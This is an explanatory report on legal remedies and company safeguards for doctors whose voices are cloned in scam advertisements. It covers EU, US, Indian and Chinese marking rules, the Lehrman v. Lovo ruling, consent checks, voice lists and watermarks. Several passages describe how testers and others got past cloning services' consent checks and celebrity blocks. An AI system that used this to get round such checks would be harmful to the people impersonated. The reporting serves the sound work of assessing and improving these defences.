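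A company that sells voice cloning to Europeans is a provider, and an affiliate who uses it to clone Eckart von Hirschhausen for a diet advertisement is a deployer. The company can comply with Article 50 even if the affiliate leaves out the disclosure. The company's mark may be invisible, so a patient on Facebook will see no warning unless the platform reads the mark and displays a label.

Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed that companies with systems already on the market by August 2 would have until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. The extension did not cover deployers, who have had to disclose deepfakes since August.

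An EU code of practice explains how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the law. Under drafts published from December 2025, providers would mark content with both signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the content. Providers would also give people a free way to check for these marks, and deployers would put a common icon on deepfakes.

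California, India and China have their own marking rules:

| Rule | Who must obey | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | Providers mark the output, and deployers disclose deepfakes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
| California's AI Transparency Act, which a 2025 amendment postponed to August 2026 | Companies whose AI generators have over a million monthly users | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, an optional visible label, and a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
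| India's IT rules, since February 2026 | Online services that let users create or alter media with AI | Prominent labels and permanent metadata | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' content |
| China's labelling measures, since September 2025 | AI generators and platforms | Visible or audible labels, and hidden labels in the file's metadata | Penalties under other laws |

India's rules also require these services to take reasonable technical measures against unlawful content, including media that deceptively depict a real person. A general cloning service therefore has to both mark fakes of a doctor and try to prevent them.

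None of these rules entitles an impersonated professional to damages for a missing mark. She can complain to a regulator, and in the EU a consumer organisation can bring an action on behalf of affected consumers. Abbas and colleagues found that such laws depend on formal powers and on institutions able to enforce them.

A mark can still help her indirectly by showing which company's software made the fake, so she knows where to send a preservation request and a subpoena for the customer's account details.

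### Lehrman v. Lovo

The fullest American ruling on a voice-cloning company concerns Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York. In *Opinion and Order*, federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) set out the facts as the actors alleged them, because a judge must assume at that stage that the allegations are true.

In 2019 a co-founder of Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs by subscription, used the freelance marketplace Fiverr to ask Sage to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. He assured her that nobody outside would hear them, and paid her $400. The next year a Lovo employee on Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings that he said were for academic research only. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee before he delivered them.

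In July 2023 the actors listened to an episode of the podcast Deadline Strike Talk and heard Lehrman's voice reading words he had never recorded. The podcast had used a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling clones of Lehrman and Sage as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and had played Sage's real recording alongside her clone in a pitch to investors.

Their lawyer wrote to Lovo that August. The company replied that it had permission, that the two voices had sold very little, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say the voices stayed available. They sued in May 2024 on behalf of themselves and other voice actors in the same position.

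Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case on July 10, 2025:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A "voice" includes a digital clone, even under an invented name |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo allegedly sold subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
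| Copyright in Sage's real recording | Survived | Lovo had used part of it for promotion |
| Copyright, over training the AI | Dismissed, with permission to rewrite | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
| Copyright, over the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover new sounds that imitate it |
| Lanham Act | Dismissed | The actors' voices were mainly the service they sold, not a sign of who had supplied it |
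| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no suitable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

Lovo argued that New York protected only dead people against digital replicas, because a 2021 amendment mentions only them. Oetken replied that state courts had already held that the older law covered computer-made images of living people, and that he saw no reason to treat voices differently.

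The judge also declined to dismiss the claim as too late. New York's one-year limit normally runs from first publication, but the clones could keep producing recordings, and each might count as a new publication. This could help a professional who discovers an old clone that someone is still using.

The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the claim about training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases. He was due to hear the request on June 16, 2026. But according to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), the company filed for liquidation on May 27, which automatically halted the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. Even if the actors won, that amount would leave little for each person once divided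 among a large group of claimants and their lawyers. There is no known ruling on whether Lovo broke the law.

### What if a stranger uploaded the voice?

The surgeon could cite Oetken's view that New York protects living people against voice clones. His reasons for rejecting the Lanham Act claim should not hurt her much, because the actors' voices were the product Lovo's customers were buying, whereas a supplement advertisement uses her identity to endorse someone else's product.

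But she has no contract with the cloning company. Unlike the actors, she also does not compete with it for customers, so their consumer protection claim would not fit her case.

Under the Civil Rights Law, she would have the most difficulty proving that the company itself used her voice. Lovo obtained the recordings, put the clones in its catalogue and advertised with them. A company whose customer uploaded her lecture can argue that only the customer used her voice. She could answer that the company used her voice for trade by charging to produce speech in it. Oetken did not have to decide that question. Her case would be stronger if the customer had shared the clone in a public library of voices and the company had promoted it.

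A California case concerns another voice that a company itself allegedly copied. David Greene, a former host at NPR, the American public radio network, says that a male voice in Google's NotebookLM, which can turn documents into podcast-like conversations, imitates his. Google says it hired a professional actor. A judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case at the outset (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*), but Greene still has to prove that the voice is his.

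### Is the company liable for carelessness?

The surgeon could also argue that the company was negligent. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. No American court is known to have held a cloning provider liable to an impersonated professional for negligence.

A company that sells cloning tools would struggle to argue that it could not foresee impersonation. Lovo, for example, warned its customers to imitate celebrities only for personal entertainment. But American courts generally do not require a business to protect strangers from other people's wrongs, even foreseeable ones, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or its own conduct created the risk. A surgeon whose likeness was cloned would argue that selling a tool that can clone anyone,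 without any checks, creates the risk.

The company could then blame the scammer, who used its software to commit the fraud that injured the surgeon. Someone else's crime can end a careless company's responsibility, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape responsibility just by blaming the thief. The surgeon's case would therefore be strongest against a service that accepted a YouTube lecture without asking any questions, and much weaker if the scammer had got past a serious consent check.

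Even then, negligence law often does not compensate for purely financial losses, such as the staff time that Jonathan Shaw's institute spent answering calls. It normally covers illness, but a patient who became ill after stopping a medicine would have to prove that the fake caused the illness.

Product liability also favours claims for physical injury. It can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. The surgeon might argue that a cloning tool was defective because it lacked an affordable consent check, but American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover damage to reputation,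 so it would help an injured patient more than a doctor whose likeness was cloned.

### Does Section 230 cover what the software generates?

An American cloning company could also invoke Section 230, which protects it only for information that someone else provided. The customer supplied the recording and typed the entire script, so the company can compare itself to the maker of a word processor, which is not responsible for the letters people write with it.

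The surgeon would answer that nobody uploaded a recording of her praising capsules. The company's software produced that recording, and she objects to the imitation. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI that generates new content. Judge Seeborg's ruling in Bouck v. Meta also supports her, but Meta's AI had allegedly written some of the false statements in that case, so her argument is weaker against a cloning tool that adds no words of its own.

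The surgeon might avoid the Section 230 question by suing over the tool's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar their claim because it concerned Snap's duty as a product designer, not anything a user had published. The surgeon could bring a similar claim over a missing consent check, but she would still have to prove that the company owed her a duty.

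### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer then cannot check uploads, close a scammer's account or recall copies. Microsoft released a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. It took the code offline the next month, saying that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended, but others had already copied it.

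The tool clauses don't cover most general open-weight models, because they treat them like any other general tool. A model adapted to reproduce one doctor's voice could be covered. The doctor could then sue the person who shared it and, after giving proper notice, perhaps the site that hosts it.

The EU AI Act exempts much open-source AI from its rules, but not from Article 50. That article applies to AI systems, so a business that builds an open-weight model into a cloning app under its own name has to mark the app's output. A scammer can delete marking code that is separate from the model, so drafts of the EU code encouraged open-weight developers to build marking into the model itself.

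In California, a company that licenses its generator to others must require them to keep the generator's ability to add hidden marks to its output. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, though revocation does not delete existing copies of the generator. From January 1, 2027, sites that offer models for download must not knowingly supply generators that do not add the required marks.

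A negligence claim against an open-weight developer would mostly concern the decision to publish the model. The developer's licence may forbid impersonation and disclaim responsibility, but it cannot bind the surgeon, who never accepted it. She would argue that a company that cannot recall a model should test it for misuse before release. The developer would answer that such a duty would make it responsible for everything strangers do with its work, and that universities and small laboratories would stop publishing. Open models also let researchers study deepfake detection and patients copy their own voices without sending recordings to a company.

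The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a commercial product can still be liable.

If a scammer makes the fake on a home computer, no cloning company can give the surgeon the scammer's name or suspend the scammer's account.

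## Which safeguards can a cloning company build, and how well do they work?

If whoever cloned the Los Angeles surgeon used a commercial service, the company handled her lecture and the capsule script before any patient saw the advertisement. It could have checked that she agreed, refused the script, or kept records that would later identify its customer. These safeguards help her at different stages:

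| Safeguard | Before the fake exists | While the advertisement is running | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked statement of consent | Deters only cautious customers | Gives the company a reason to close the account | Shows that the customer lied |
| Live reading matched to the uploaded voice | Can prevent the clone | Little, once a scammer has passed it | Leaves a recording of whoever gave consent |
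| List of protected voices | Can prevent the clone if she is on the list | Can prevent further clones if she joins | Little |
| Script screening | Can stop the sales pitch | Can stop new versions of it | May show that the company noticed the pitch |
| Watermark or provenance record | Little | Helps platforms recognise and label the fake | Identifies the company whose software made it |
| Customer identification | Deters people who would have to give their real names | Helps the company refuse the same customer again | Gives her someone to sue |
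| Logs | Nothing | Help the company find the customer's other fakes | Connect the clip to an account |

A live reading protects the surgeon best, because it can prevent the fake even if she has not registered anywhere. In early 2025, most leading voice services did not ask for one.

### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, much as a scammer would clone the surgeon's voice from her lecture. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked the researchers only to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning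 Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

The other two companies had stronger checks. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, and Descript required a spoken statement of consent. The researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check, so an NBC News report carried by NBC Miami counts five services with weak safeguards. The report describes Descript's check as somewhat effective.

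Claburn reports in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new customers only for a name and an email address. So although Descript had the best consent check, it knew little about who its customers were. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, which at least created a payment record. The others were free.

The test identified which checks the companies had but did not measure how often scammers got past them. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "implemented robust safeguards". Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to a later complaint against the company. More than 75,000 people then backed a call for the FTC to investigate cloning companies (Consumer Reports, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*).

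### What has changed since the test?

Speechify has changed its consent check the most. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026), which law students at UCLA prepared and addressed to the FTC and attorneys general, describes a new test of the service. The testers opened accounts without proving their identity and cloned both a private person and a public figure. Speechify still relied on users ticking a box to confirm consent, and the complaint called its additional script-reading step ineffective.

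On September 23, Speechify stopped accepting unverified consent through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses to create clones. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the speaker must now read aloud a single-use phrase from the company. Speechify checks the words, compares the voice with the uploaded sample, and keeps the recording. The company gave customers less notice than usual because "cloning a voice without checking the speaker agreed is a safety liability".

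The complaint may not have caused this change. In July, Speechify had already announced in its API changelog that staff would approve each cloned voice on a newer model while the company evaluated stronger safeguards.

Speechify's new check does not affect existing clones, so a clone of the surgeon made in August could still work in December. The published change concerns the API, whereas the testers used Speechify's consumer products.

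According to ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company blocks clones of celebrities and other "high risk" voices, vets customers when they sign up, and requires technological verification for Professional Voice Cloning, its more accurate service. Fora Soft, a software company, reports that customers may make a professional clone only of their own voice. ElevenLabs does not list the same verification for instant cloning, which starts at $6 a month. ElevenLabs acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes miss malicious users and block honest ones.

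Other companies have shown that a spoken consent check is practical. Microsoft asks developers who use its personal voice service for a recording of the speaker's consent, along with the names of the speaker and the company. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) provides example code for a "voice consent gate" that developers can build into their tools.

### A live consent check in detail

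PatientDesk AI, which sells Turkish speech software, has published an unusually frank account of its controls. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to clone a voice with the company's system. An instant clone needs 3 to 30 seconds of speech. For a professional clone, the company adapts its model to one speaker using one to five minutes of recordings.

Customers must state that they have the speaker's consent for either kind, and the company stores that statement with the voice. For a professional clone, the speaker must also take a live test:

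1. The website displays a random Turkish sentence, one of about three million possibilities, which expires after 15 minutes.
2. The speaker reads it aloud in the browser.
3. Speech recognition software checks that the words are right.
4. Other software describes the voice in the reading and the voice in the uploaded recordings as two lists of numbers, and calculates how similar they are.
5. The company refuses the clone if the similarity score is below 0.45.

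Saygili and colleagues tested this threshold on recordings of 13 volunteers. It rejected 0.5% of 84 comparisons between recordings of the same person and accepted 0.45% of 2,460 comparisons between different people. The sample was small, and the first figure must be an estimate rather than a count, because 0.5% of 84 is less than one comparison. The volunteers were also cooperative, so the results do not show how well the check would resist a determined scammer.

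This check would be useful to a surgeon because the company doesn't need to know who she is, only whether the person reading the sentence is the person in the uploaded lecture. A stranger's voice should fail the check whether the lecture is by Norman Swan or by a doctor known only to her patients.

However, an instant clone requires no live reading. In one of the team's tests, instant clones scored 0.66 for similarity to the original speaker, against 0.77 for professional clones, but a short advertisement may not need an exact copy. The team acknowledges that the service has no watermark and no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. It plans to add watermarks and extend the live check to instant clones.

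### Could a list protect every doctor?

A company that does not require a live reading can compare each upload with a list of protected voices. This can work for a few celebrities but becomes much harder as the list grows, because each added voice creates another chance of a false match.

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people in 0.01% of comparisons, or one in 10,000. With 10,000 doctors on the list, it makes 10,000 comparisons for each upload:

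10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 false alarm per upload, on average.

| Voices on the list | Average false alarms per upload at a rate of 0.01% | Rate needed for only one false alarm per 100 uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 doctors | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 million doctors, roughly the number in the United States | 100 | 0.000001% |

If 50,000 customers uploaded voices in a day and five of them were cloning doctors on the list of 10,000, the company would get about 50,000 false alarms and at most five real ones. At the 0.45% rate that Saygili and colleagues measured, each upload would trigger 45 false alarms. That rate is tolerable for a live consent check, which makes only one comparison, but not for checking uploads against a long list.

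In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) tested a similar approach on 1,168 Japanese voice actors, about 1,100 of whom were on the list. General-purpose software trained on English speech wrongly matched 48.9% of real recordings of 65 freelance actors who were not on the list to someone who was. Software trained on Japanese voice actors reduced this to 17.5%. Clones of the freelancers produced false matches at broadly similar rates, so the main cause was the number of similar voices on the list.

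With the general-purpose software, each real recording matched an average of 3.9 listed actors, or about 0.35% of comparisons, which is close to the rate for PatientDesk AI's check. But about half the recordings matched nobody, so the false alarms were concentrated on certain voices. A company using such a list might stop fewer honest customers than the average suggests, but those it did stop would seem to match several people at once.

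The general-purpose software also missed clones of actors who were on the list. At the original setting, it recognised 68.2% of one set of these clones and wrongly named another actor for 19%. When Kato made it stricter, wrong names fell to 0.3%, but it recognised only 14.2%. The software trained on voice actors recognised 57.1% with almost no wrong names.

Doctors' voices may be easier to tell apart than those of voice actors, who perform many characters. Kato found voice actors 1.7 to 4.3 times harder to distinguish than members of the public. But a list of every doctor would be hundreds of times longer than Kato's, and Kato found that errors increase as the list grows. Kato recommends using voice matching to detect possible clones, with human review, and not for automatic enforcement.

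A company could respond to a match by asking for a live reading instead of refusing the upload. A false match would then delay an honest customer by a minute. But if the company asked everyone for a live reading, it would hardly need the list. YouTube can accept more false matches in its likeness matching because the enrolled person reviews them before requesting a removal.

A short list also leaves out most professionals. ElevenLabs does not appear to offer a way for a local surgeon to join its list. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers have reason to target people who have less legal and platform protection than celebrities. Even famous people cannot rely entirely on a list. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* found that an early version did not reliably protect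 President Biden.

### Screening the script

The company can also use software to check what the customer wants the clone to say, and refuse suspicious scripts or send them to staff. Consumer Reports recommended refusing phrases common in scams, according to Jikguard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). In the Consumer Federation of America's test, Speechify's voices read a false tax demand and a supposed grandchild's plea for bail money without any warning.

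A filter for those scripts would probably miss the capsule advertisement, which sounds like ordinary marketing. To catch it, the company would need to look for promises to cure a disease or advice to stop a prescribed drug. For a cloned financial commentator, it would look for promises of guaranteed returns. The same filter might stop a hospital from dubbing a genuine lecture about metformin into another language.

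The company could avoid many of these mistakes by holding a script with medical claims only if nobody had verified the speaker's consent. A surgeon who had passed the live check could then talk about arthritis without delay.

Script screening is also one of the few safeguards against invented doctors. A customer can pick a stock voice and have it claim 13 years' experience as a gynecologist. A consent check doesn't prevent this, because the voice's owner has already agreed to its use, but screening could flag the claim in the script. No company seems to have published how many fake medical endorsements its screening catches or how many honest scripts it blocks.

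### Tracing a clip to a customer

A watermark hidden in a recording, or a signed provenance record attached to the file, can show which company's software made the recording, but not whether the speaker agreed to it. A hospital's authorised translation and a scammer's advertisement could carry the same mark. Platforms can also lose an attached record when they convert an upload to another format, and a recording without a mark may have come from a cloning service that adds none.

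ElevenLabs uses C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records, and offers a public tool that estimates whether its software made a clip. In January 2024, someone used a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that the tool gave a cleaned-up copy of the audio an 84% match. That score applies to one recording and does not measure the tool's overall accuracy. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, said the tool is one of the first he tries because so many people use ElevenLabs.

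A match identifies the company, which then needs its logs to identify the customer. A useful log would include the uploaded sample, the consent recording, the script, the time, and the account's payment details. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, reports that ElevenLabs can trace its output to the user who made it. The surgeon would still need a subpoena to see these logs.

The log is of little use if the customer gave a false name. Consumer Reports recommended collecting payment details, which are harder to invent than an email address. A scammer may still use another person's card, but the company can at least link accounts that use the same card.

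Privacy concerns limit how long a company should keep records of a clone. PatientDesk AI deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training a professional clone, which protects honest customers from leaks. But the videos of David Taylor-Robinson were still online more than six weeks after he found them, and by then a company with that policy would have deleted the recording used to make them. A company could reasonably delete the voice sample quickly and keep the consent record and account details longer.

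### How can someone who is not a customer complain?

The person in a fake is usually not the cloning company's customer, so she needs a complaint form that does not require a subscription. The main services differ in what they ask for:

- **ElevenLabs** has a separate form for people who believe someone used their voice without consent. Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), the company can remove content or close an account. It may give information to the authorities if the law requires this or to prevent serious harm.
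- **Google** accepts complaints about images and videos made with its own AI, but not audio files. The person must be an adult with a personal Google account and pass a selfie check. The complaint goes ahead only if Google recognises the content as its own. The company may restrict the user responsible, but it does not tell the person the outcome, and she must request removal separately.
- **Fish Audio**, another voice-cloning service, lets voice owners dispute a clone in its library. Fish Audio (2026) asks for documents that prove who is complaining and that the voice or recording belongs to them or their client.

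The surgeon could use Google's form only if she knew or guessed that its software had made the video. Her hospital could not easily file it for her, because Google does not accept work accounts and needs her face for the selfie check. Fish Audio's process better suits a lawyer or a professional body acting for her.

Even a successful complaint may come after a clone has been widely used. ElevenLabs' library contained an unauthorised clone of David Bateson, the voice of Agent 47 in the video game series Hitman. About 7,500 users had used it, according to Piracy Monitor's *Illegally cloned voice of 'Hitman' game's Agent 47 taken down*. The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for rights holders, got the clone removed from the public library and users' private libraries, but users kept the recordings they had already made. A doctor whose voice was cloned in this way would still have to get platforms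 to take down each advertisement that used it.

### Do open-weight models make these safeguards pointless?

A scammer refused by one company can switch to a less careful one or download an open-weight model. PatientDesk AI keeps Alania-2's weights private, but it generated most of the model's training audio with a larger voice-cloning model that anyone can download. Kato made all the clones in the voice-actor study with publicly available systems. The software trained on voice actors still recognised the target 81.8% of the time in clones from the best system, so these systems can copy a voice closely.

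Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, told The Register that open-source software complicates matters but that pressing American companies to do better is still worthwhile. Running an open-source model at home takes equipment, time and some skill, so an affiliate who wants twenty versions of an advertisement by the afternoon may prefer a website that costs a few dollars. If the websites with the easiest tools all required a live reading, some people would give up and others would produce fewer fakes.

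This argument weakens as free tools get easier to use. A letter to ElevenLabs from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites researchers who found that people with limited technical skill can already get the tools for cloning a voice during a live call. Someone can also build a simple app around an open-weight model, leave out the consent check, and sell access to people who could not run the model themselves.

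Nobody appears to have measured how many scammers stop, and how many switch to another service, when a popular service adds a real consent check. Speechify could help by publishing how many cloning attempts its new check has refused since September and whether complaints about unauthorised clones have fallen.
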